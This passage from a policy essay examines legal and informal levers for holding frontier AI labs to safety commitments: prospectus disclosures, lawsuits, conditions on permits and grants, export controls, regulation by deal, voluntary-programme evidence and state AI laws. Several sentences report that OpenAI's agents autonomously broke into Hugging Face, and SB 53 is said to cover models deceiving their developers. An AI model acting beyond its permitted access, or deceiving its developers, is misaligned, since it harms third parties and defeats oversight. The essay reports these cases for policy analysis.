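The same law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since an investor who was warned cannot easily claim to have been misled. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also listed its relations with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation as risks to the business, which supports the view that official approval has commercial value.

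Readers disagreed about how frank the prospectus was. Mills called its warnings the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that Anthropic mentioned the existential danger only briefly and played it down to sound like a normal company. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Investors who have read that have little reason to complain if the company keeps racing, though they might if it stopped.

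Securities law protects investors' money, so a company whose model harms the public without hurting its share price may breach no duty to shareholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) calls for AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. He points out that investors got theirs after the railway manias. A public prospectus would need its own law, because people who have not bought securities could not sue under the existing one.

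Consumer-protection law covers promises to customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A lab that advertised its model as independently audited would be making a specific claim that the commission could check. A sentence in the accord about what companies "should" do is much harder to treat as deception. Duball noticed that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

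California has made some promises directly enforceable. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. At its May revenue, Anthropic brings in that much in about 11 minutes. Courts have yet to settle what counts as a violation, and lawyers who want to avoid fines will advise companies to write "may" instead of "will". The law therefore also gives companies a reason to promise less. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain.

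### Suing over a breach, and over the race itself

OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The law firm Gerstein Harrow and the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed it in San Francisco under California's law against computer intrusion. They argue that OpenAI is not excused because the agents acted on their own.

The plaintiffs do not need the accord, which OpenAI signed after the breach, but it could be useful evidence in a later case. Someone suing for negligence has to show that a company took less care than a reasonable one would have. A lab will find it hard to call outside audits impractical when one of its own leaders and the leaders of five other companies have signed a document recommending them. Courts could consider this evidence without treating the accord as binding. This may be the accord's most important legal effect,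 although no court has tested it.

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a broader suit to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which makes xAI's models, from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

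I expect this suit to fail in its main aim. California generally lets private plaintiffs sue over unfair practices only if they have already lost money or property, and a judge would hesitate to halt a whole industry without a statute that clearly allowed it. But the suit could still force companies to hand over internal documents, which would show far more about their conduct than a scorecard can. It also creates a dilemma for the companies' lawyers, because shareholders may sue a company that leaves a danger out of its prospectus, but the nonprofits could quote a prospectus that describes the danger fully.

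### When customers cannot see safety and every rival signs

Reputation pushes a company to improve what its customers can judge, such as the food in a restaurant. An AI lab's customers can tell whether a model writes good software, but not whether it would help someone make a weapon or whether a thief could steal its weights. Suppose a serious audit programme costs a lab $300 million a year, and a proven safety record would bring in an extra $900 million of profit from cautious customers. If customers can recognise the safer lab only 20% of the time, the programme brings in $180 million, which is $120 million less than it costs. Reputation alone would pay for the audits only if customers recognised the safer lab more than a third of the time.

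Anthropic, which had the highest grade in the July index, and xAI, which failed, both signed the accord. A customer who looks only at the signatures will treat the two alike, so xAI gains more from signing than Anthropic does. Refusing to sign might stand out more, but Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, and there is no public evidence that either has lost business as a result.

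A common text helps because a lab is less afraid of falling behind if it expects its rivals to pay for audits too. A disaster at one of the six companies could also turn voters against all of them, so each has a reason to want the others to comply. But they need some way to check on one another, and the accord provides only for meetings.

Employees can see much more than customers. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI ignored security concerns that its staff raised months before the Hugging Face breach. A lab that depends on a few hundred researchers may fear losing them more than it fears a bad grade, provided they can speak freely. Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for undermining Meta's whistleblower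 policy.

Outsiders would learn more if companies had to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor and the systems it could examine, and list unresolved problems. Customers and insurers could then compare the six companies, and officials could praise only those that had kept their commitments.

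## What the law allows when a benefit carries a condition

Officials can praise or criticise an AI company for almost any reason. But when they control something the company needs, such as a permit or a grant, the law limits what they can ask for in return. In the United States, four questions decide most disputes about a condition: whether a statute authorises it, whether it is related to the benefit, whether it makes the company give up a constitutional right, and whether an official is using informal threats to get what the law does not allow. Courts have had few chances to apply these questions to AI, so the best guide is older cases about highways, beach houses, AIDS charities and insurance for gun owners.

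### Whether a statute authorises the condition

Congress controls federal spending, and an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding Conditions* (2021), grant recipients can challenge conditions that an agency adds on its own if those conditions exceed its powers. Officials also need a statute to require a licence. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argued that the Trump administration had no authority to make labs submit their models for vetting, but could set up a voluntary scheme.

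A month later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get a licence, without the public comment that normally comes before a new rule. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

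*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal basis plausible, at least for the models' weights. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet and get answers, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such an exchange is an export. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The department could reply that a foreign lab with enough of the model's answers can train a copy of it. The essay compares this with ordinary software, whose source code a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct from the version that computers run. The rule on foreign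 nationals inside the country still excludes that version.

The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. The House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The November rule on rented computing has a firmer legal basis because it requires a licence for the chips and not for the rental. The objection that the duty on Nvidia's China sales is an unlawful export fee also depends on what Congress authorised.

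### Which existing powers could reach frontier AI

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked the federal powers that might support a system for tracking and licensing chips, training and releases. They concluded that no combination of existing laws would support a complete system. Results since then have been mixed for the four groups of powers they considered most promising.

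| Power, in the order of the 2024 ranking | What officials can do with it | Use for AI oversight, as judged in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, move orders up the queue and subsidise production | In use for reporting, and reasonably likely to be used further | Trump revoked the reporting order, and Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic |
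| Export controls | Require licences for goods, software and technical data | In use for chips, and likely to be used further | Commerce applied them to two AI models and tightened them for chips that serve Chinese customers remotely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency | In use for checks on cloud customers, and might be used further | Trump revoked the 2023 AI order that had invoked it |
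| Conditions on federal funding | Attach terms to contracts and grants | Reasonably likely | The Pentagon used contract terms to remove a lab's restrictions |

After the events of 2026, export controls belong at the top of this list. Officials can impose them on one company within hours, and have shown that they will. They have much less experience using the Defense Production Act to restrain a company. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies used it to get masks and ventilators made sooner, and no administration has used the Act's power to allocate scarce materials since the Cold War. Congress also renews the Act only for fixed periods (the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025), so a permanent licensing system could not safely depend on it.

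Section 708 of the Act may be more useful than its more dramatic provisions. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protects those companies against antitrust suits. Labs may worry that a court will treat them as a cartel if they jointly pause a dangerous line of research or share test results. Presidential approval could remove that worry when the signatories of the September accord meet to develop standards.

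Conditions on contracts are legally safer than conditions on grants. Courts generally let the president add a contract term that has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing, and LawAI expected safety terms in federal AI contracts to pass this lenient test. It thought similar terms on grants would probably have to come from Congress. The government could also bar its contractors from dealing with labs that ignore the terms, which LawAI called novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court.

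The Federal Trade Commission ranked next. It has sued many companies for careless data security, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. The commission could try the same approach with a lab that protects its model badly. LawAI thought this might work for a while but doubted that a consumer agency was the right body for weapons risks. Laws on nuclear secrets and biological weapons ranked lower still, because officials would have to stretch them well beyond their past uses.

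### Whether the condition is related to the benefit

In the 1980s, Congress withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that refused to set a minimum drinking age of 21, and South Dakota sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* in 1987. Congress had stated the condition clearly. The condition served one purpose of the highway money, safe travel between states, and did not make the states violate anyone's constitutional rights. The Court called the 5% penalty "relatively mild encouragement", according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole*.

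In *NFIB v. Sebelius* in 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not take away a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A state that refused could have lost more than 10% of its budget, a threat the Court called "a gun to the head". South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget in an earlier case over the drinking age. Congress can therefore offer states new money to adopt a new policy, but it cannot pressure them by threatening to withdraw large sums they already rely on.

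These cases matter for the executive order that threatens to withhold leftover broadband money from states with strict AI laws. The states' best argument is that Congress provided the money for internet access and did not mention AI regulation. Internet access is also much less closely related to AI regulation than highways are to drunk driving. The coercion argument is weaker, because many states have never received the leftover money and so do not rely on it to run existing services.

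These cases would help a company less because they rest largely on the independence of the states. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has not settled whether every limit also protects private recipients. Courts usually expect a company that dislikes the terms of a grant to turn the money down.

Landowners have stronger protection, because they need a permit to use property they already own. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission said the house would block the public's view of the sea, and made the permit conditional on a public path along the family's beach. The Supreme Court ruled that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" to the problem the building causes. The path failed this test because it would not restore the view from the road.

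In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court also limited how much a government can demand. A shop owner in Oregon wanted to expand her store, and the city demanded part of her land for flood control and a cycle path. The Court accepted that a bigger shop might bring more traffic, but found that the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between its demand and that effect. *Koontz* later extended these rules to demands for money, as *Leveling the Playing Field* explains, and *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) extended them to conditions set by legislation as well as those negotiated by officials.

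A county can make a data centre pay for the roads and water pipes it needs. But if the county demands $50 million for a new school that the data centre's few employees will hardly use, the developer has a good chance of winning in court.

### Whether the company has to give up a constitutional right

A condition can be closely related to a programme and still be unlawful. In 2003 Congress provided billions of dollars for charities fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Charities could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy that explicitly opposed it. Several charities wanted to stay neutral, partly because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infections.

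In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a condition that required charities receiving federal money to oppose prostitution officially. The government may decide what its own money pays for, but it may not use the money to "regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself". A charity could keep its federal projects separate from its private ones, but it could not officially oppose prostitution and stay neutral in its private work. The Court admitted that the line is hard to draw, because officials can describe almost any condition as part of the programme.

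On this reasoning, a federal agency could buy an AI model that avoids political opinions, because the agency decides what it is paying for. It would have a much weaker legal case if it required the lab to change the model it sells to the public, or to praise the administration's AI policy. A testing condition is easier to defend, because it requires the lab to give access, not to express a belief. But requiring the lab to publish officials' opinion of its model under the lab's own name could raise the same legal problem as the charities' policy.

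It is less clear whether a model is itself protected speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, reasoning that source code can express ideas. LawAI thought the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, because they are instructions for a computer and people cannot read them. A model's answers are closer to ordinary speech. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, two courts gave different answers to the more familiar question of whether officials had punished a company for its public statements.

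### Whether officials are using threats the law does not allow

Officials can also pressure a company through the businesses it depends on. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which was illegal. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that she was less interested in the company's other violations so long as it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its business with the NRA.

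In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that these claims, if true, described a violation of free speech. An official may argue against a group as strongly as she likes, but may not use her power over other companies to punish the group's views. Courts look at the official's authority, what she said and how the listener reacted. It did not matter whether Lloyd's had heard a threat or an offer of leniency, since both depended on Vullo's power to prosecute.

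A frontier lab depends on far more regulated companies than the NRA did. If an official offered to drop an investigation of a cloud provider in return for the provider no longer hosting a lab critical of the government, *Vullo* would apply almost directly. The lab might still get no damages. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

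*Vullo* is also less useful to a lab when officials want something other than to suppress its speech. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) described the June testing system as "voluntary" but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it the functional equivalent of licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Even if both are right, threatening a lab to make it accept testing does not necessarily violate its speech rights. The lab would have to show that the officials lacked statutory authority, acted arbitrarily, or singled it out for something it had said. The Cato Institute (2026) considered retaliation a particular risk for AI because people use AI to create expressive work.

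### Faster permits in return for testing

Officials might offer a lab faster permits for a data centre on the condition that it lets the government test its models before release. Whether the law allows this depends heavily on who makes the offer and how.

| Question | A county planning board makes the offer by itself | Congress creates a national fast track with this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a statute? | Planning law covers land use, not AI models | The act names the testers, the models and the time limit |
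| Is testing related to the benefit? | It does nothing about noise, traffic or water use | The fast track is for secure AI sites, and tests cover models trained or run there |
| Does the lab give up a right? | It must reveal a trade secret to get its permit | It can use the ordinary permit route, and testers must keep its secrets |
| Are there informal threats? | The board hints that other applications will stall | Every lab gets the same written terms |
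| Likely result | Unlawful | Probably lawful |

The board could not justify its condition by showing that an early opening is worth far more to the lab than the tests would cost. Under *Dolan*, a court compares the condition with the harm the building causes, such as damage to the neighbours' roads, and leaving a model untested does not add to that harm.

Congress's version would be legally safest if the ordinary route stayed as quick as before. If officials let ordinary applications sit for three years, a court might conclude that the "fast" track had become the only real way to get a permit. Congress would also have to be careful about scope, because a duty to test models trained at the site fits the programme's purpose, but a duty covering everything the lab makes worldwide looks more like a general AI law. Congress could pass such a law, but it would do better to pass it openly than to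 attach it to a permit.

An executive order without a new statute falls between these two versions. Permit laws generally list what an agency must consider, such as damage to wetlands, and a lab's attitude to model testing is not on the list. If an agency delayed one developer for that reason, the developer could ask a court to overturn the decision as arbitrary. The president has more discretion when the government is a landlord or a customer, so testing terms in a federal lease, like those of January 2025, are easier to defend than the same terms in a permit.

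### Regulation by deal

A new act of Congress can take years, so officials negotiate instead. A deal also lets them avoid most of the normal process for making a rule, in which an agency has to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons that a court can review. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government rescued companies through a series of hurried agreements. The law professors Steven Davidoff Solomon and David Zaring called this practice "regulation by deal" and argued that the government had stretched the law without breaking it. A blog post, *Davidoff & Zaring on the government’s response to the financial crisis*, was harsher and described gaps in the law that officials had exploited.

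The main defence of making deals without a comment period is speed, since a bank can fail over a weekend. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018), in *Transactional Administration*, accept this and would leave officials largely free to make deals in a financial crisis. They cite estimates that the government paid out $623 billion in the rescues and got back about $698 billion, but note that the figures don't account for the risk that the investments would fail.

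Critics object to deals as an everyday way of governing. The public learns the terms only after officials have agreed to them, and outsiders usually cannot sue over someone else's contract. The company could sue, but it may fear reprisals. Hasty terms can also last. Ten years after the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it still had not found a way to end that control.

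The Commerce Department could argue that the Fable 5 order was an emergency measure. If a model can help attackers break into hospitals, waiting 60 days for comments would be absurd. That argument supports the first letter better than the later settlement, which took more than two weeks to reach. In its letter of 26 June, the department mentioned Anthropic's commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

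Davidoff Solomon and Zaring suggest that the government publish its deals, wait before they take effect and treat similar companies alike. A waiting period would defeat the purpose of an emergency order, but Congress could make such an order expire after, say, 14 days unless the department publishes its reasons. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this rule the department would have had to publish its reasons to keep them in place that long.

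### British planning and European state aid

British planning law has a test much like the American one. An English council can count a developer's binding promise in favour of an application only if the promise is necessary to make the project acceptable in planning terms, directly related to it, and fair in scale. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of permission for a wind turbine in Gloucestershire because the council had taken into account the developer's offer to give 4% of the turbine's turnover to a community fund. A promise to let the AI Security Institute test models would almost certainly fail this test. Councils will also have to be careful with the Data Centre Covenant's Local Benefit Plans, since an owner's offer of money to the town is not a lawful reason to approve a building. Ministers can still reward such promises with help outside the planning system,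 if they have the legal power to give it.

The European Union is stricter about public money. A member state generally has to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before giving selected companies a subsidy or tax break that could distort competition, though some types of aid are exempt. If it grants the aid without approval, the company may have to repay it with interest. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Ireland had to recover €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple.

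A government could propose a data centre grant that required safety testing, but it would have to justify the aid itself and could not attach terms that broke other EU law. The state aid rules would not usually apply to a faster permit, because it involves no public money. They make sudden changes to a grant much harder, because a member state also needs approval to alter aid substantially. Washington turned Intel's grant into a shareholding within a few weeks, which a European government would have struggled to do.

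## What is lost when compliance rests on goodwill

American officials may ask an AI company for almost anything, as long as they do not back the request with a threat they have no power to make. Most federal safety arrangements with frontier labs are such requests. A company agrees to stay on good terms with the government, and it can stop complying when that no longer suits it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws instead.

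### How informal arrangements fail

When compliance rests on goodwill, a company loses little by breaking its word. Suppose an outside audit would delay a launch by two weeks and cost a lab $100 million in sales. If the lab expects bad press for skipping the audit to cost it $30 million, skipping saves it $70 million, or the full $100 million if nobody finds out. A lab is most likely to cut corners like this when rivals are close behind.

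A new order or a new president can also end the arrangement. President Biden's security terms for federal land lasted six months, and no developer had signed a lease under them. A lab that needs two years to build a security programme has good reason to wait if it expects the rule behind it to last only one. Companies can reverse themselves too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but the company alone decides when to resume.

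Secret terms make these losses harder to see. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled the Fable 5 dispute "outside of public view", according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They wanted to know within 30 days what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a lab, formally or informally, to change a model, and how officials record such requests. If officials leave no record, a court or a later administration has nothing to check. In early October, Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published its testing framework and that Democrats were still pressing for it.

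The senators also warned that customers who cannot predict whether a model will stay available will avoid depending on it, perhaps by choosing a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the government's order against Anthropic. Other news may have contributed, but a bank that lost Fable 5 overnight had an obvious reason to look for a second supplier.

Officials who decide each case separately can also favour companies they like. This can happen without corruption, because officials come to trust the people they talk to most often. In June 2026 Anthropic received a legal order while OpenAI received a request. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but without a published standard, neither OpenAI's rivals nor the officials can show whether it was favouritism.

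Informal systems also suit large companies, which can afford to maintain relationships in Washington. Suppose a lab needs a $10 million team of lawyers and former officials to learn what the government wants. The team would cost about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year. Finding out about a published rule costs much less, and a legislature can exempt small companies from it.

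### When officials come to need the companies

A government that relies on AI companies for economic growth or for its own work is less likely to punish them. Chen, writing for the research institute Data & Society, cites an estimate that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology. The estimate probably overstates the dependence, since some of the money and workers would have gone to other projects. But a president who takes credit for the boom will hesitate to interrupt it. The AI Now Institute adds that seven large technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500 index, so a sharp fall in their value would hurt millions of savers.

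Both organisations argue that state support increases corporate power. Chen argues that loans and tax breaks move the risk of AI spending to the public without giving it a share of the rewards. Chen adds that they lead to more data centres that must earn a return, which makes it harder for residents to oppose a site or for workers to resist AI management. The AI Now Institute expects public investment to commit the country to the largest models and the companies that build them, even if smaller models would serve the public better.

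This argument applies best to loan guarantees, which give the government a financial stake in a lab's survival. It also applies to procurement, as the Pentagon found when agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos model soon after it had excluded the company. It applies less to permit conditions, which put no public money at risk.

Defenders of partnership can reply that only a government that partners with AI companies learns about a dangerous model early enough to warn hospitals and power companies. A fine imposed after the release comes too late to help them prepare.

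This is a good reason to cooperate, but a law can also produce early information. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which may include unreleased models. A company's lawyers will probably answer a legal demand as narrowly as they can, though, whereas engineers who trust a tester may mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. The best arrangement is probably to require some disclosure by law and seek more through cooperation. Without the legal minimum, a company can punish a tester for an unwelcome finding by sharing less next time.

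### What voluntary environmental programmes achieved

No one has yet measured whether voluntary AI commitments make models safer, but economists have studied voluntary pollution programmes for decades. They can compare companies that joined with similar ones that did not, because American law has required factories to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s.

The Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 Program appeared to succeed. Launched in 1991, it asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies received public recognition but faced no penalty for failing, and they reached the second target a year early. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants in the chemical industry with companies that stayed out, adjusting for the kinds of company that tend to join. They found that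 joining led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It also reduced companies' short-term returns, which suggests that participants made real changes.

Later studies were less favourable. The agency measured reductions from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before the programme existed. The Clean Air Act was also already forcing companies to phase out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded those two and found no reduction in health-weighted emissions in several major industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, attributed much of the decline to a trend that had started earlier.

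The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but the industry added outside certification only after more than a decade. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. Companies may have used their membership to hide poor performance.

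A British scheme shows that a penalty is not enough if the target is too easy. In 2001 Britain introduced a tax on business energy. Plants in energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount by agreeing to energy targets, and could lose it if they missed them. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing*, compared plants that paid the full tax with plants that had the discount, and used the eligibility rules to separate the effect of the tax from other differences. The full tax cut plants' energy use per unit of output by about 18% more than the discounted tax and its targets did, so the government had given up most of an effective tax in return for targets that required smaller cuts.

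The general lesson applies to AI better than the numbers do. AI companies that sign a safety accord with no penalty for breaking it face the same temptation to neglect their commitments as members of Responsible Care, since they share the good reputation whether or not they comply. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and officials can watch six signatories more closely than they could watch hundreds of factories.

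A bigger difference is that inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can directly measure how likely a lab is to cause a catastrophe. A careful lab also cannot offset the risk from a careless one, whereas a clean factory can offset pollution from a dirty one. Researchers will struggle to repeat the pollution studies for AI, because they will not be able to compare companies that made a promise with those that did not. California must publish its first report on AI safety incidents by January 2027, but the report has to be anonymised.

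### Speed, uncertainty and a deadlocked Congress

Speed is a strong argument for informal tools. Legislators proposed California's law in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. If rivals overtake a leading model in about three months, six generations of models could be released and overtaken before those audits. By contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with its order.

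Voluntary action can also go further than any existing law, but companies that take it without legal protection may be sued. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. No American statute could have made them do it. Lau and colleagues report that four customers soon filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown.

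Flexibility matters too, because scientists still disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a lab trains an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the law won't cover it until legislators change the definition. State officials must recommend updates every year but cannot adopt them. The federal testing order instead uses a threshold based on a model's hacking ability, which officials can revise whenever they learn more.

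Congress has not offered an alternative. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed their accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety reviews. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

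Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. This blocked the shortcut but did not show how a majority would have voted. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that a federal law had to deal with the growing number of state laws. Roll Call reported that he was working with senators from both parties on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

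Another attempt had failed two weeks earlier, when Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, described as a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

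Voluntary arrangements are a reasonable response to deadlock, but can also help to prolong it. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. Johnson might have resisted a law anyway, but the accord gave him an alternative to cite. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing huge stock market listings would put safety ahead of profit. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes a bill more likely to pass, though President Trump could veto it.

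### What three states require

The state laws apply mainly to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | Similar framework and reports, plus registration and disclosure of owners | Similar framework and reports, plus an annual audit |
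| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life.

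Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them an emerging patchwork, which is also Cruz's complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they share a core template. A company can probably comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty, so the differences are a weak argument for overriding the laws.

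California can fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks or for misleading the public about whether they follow them, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law also protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general or federal officials. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections make the state more likely to learn of a breach.

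The law is weaker in what it counts as an incident. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so a similar breach might not have to be reported unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Before passing the bill, legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier draft included audits from 2030, to give auditors time to prepare, but the final law has none.

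California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a defence contract could in principle stop a lab from telling the state something the law would otherwise require it to report.

Illinois has gone furthest on independent checks by requiring an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a significant duty that neither California nor New York imposes. According to a summary by the software supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily.

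New York created an office inside its financial regulator that can write further rules, which lets the state adapt without passing a new law each time. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure rules, so the office will depend less on the state budget. It still has to find staff, and made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

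There has been little enforcement so far. California does not appear to have publicly fined anyone under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the other two laws are not yet in force. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Florida is instead seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

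Even a $3 million fine will not deter a leading lab. The laws may work mainly because they create official records, protect employees and make false statements risky. A company that is late in reporting an incident to New York may also have to explain itself to investors and customers.

### How to make a lever firmer

Officials have options between an informal agreement and a full statute. They can start by publishing the terms, including what the company receives and what it must do. This takes little effort and lets employees, competitors and journalists notice a breach.

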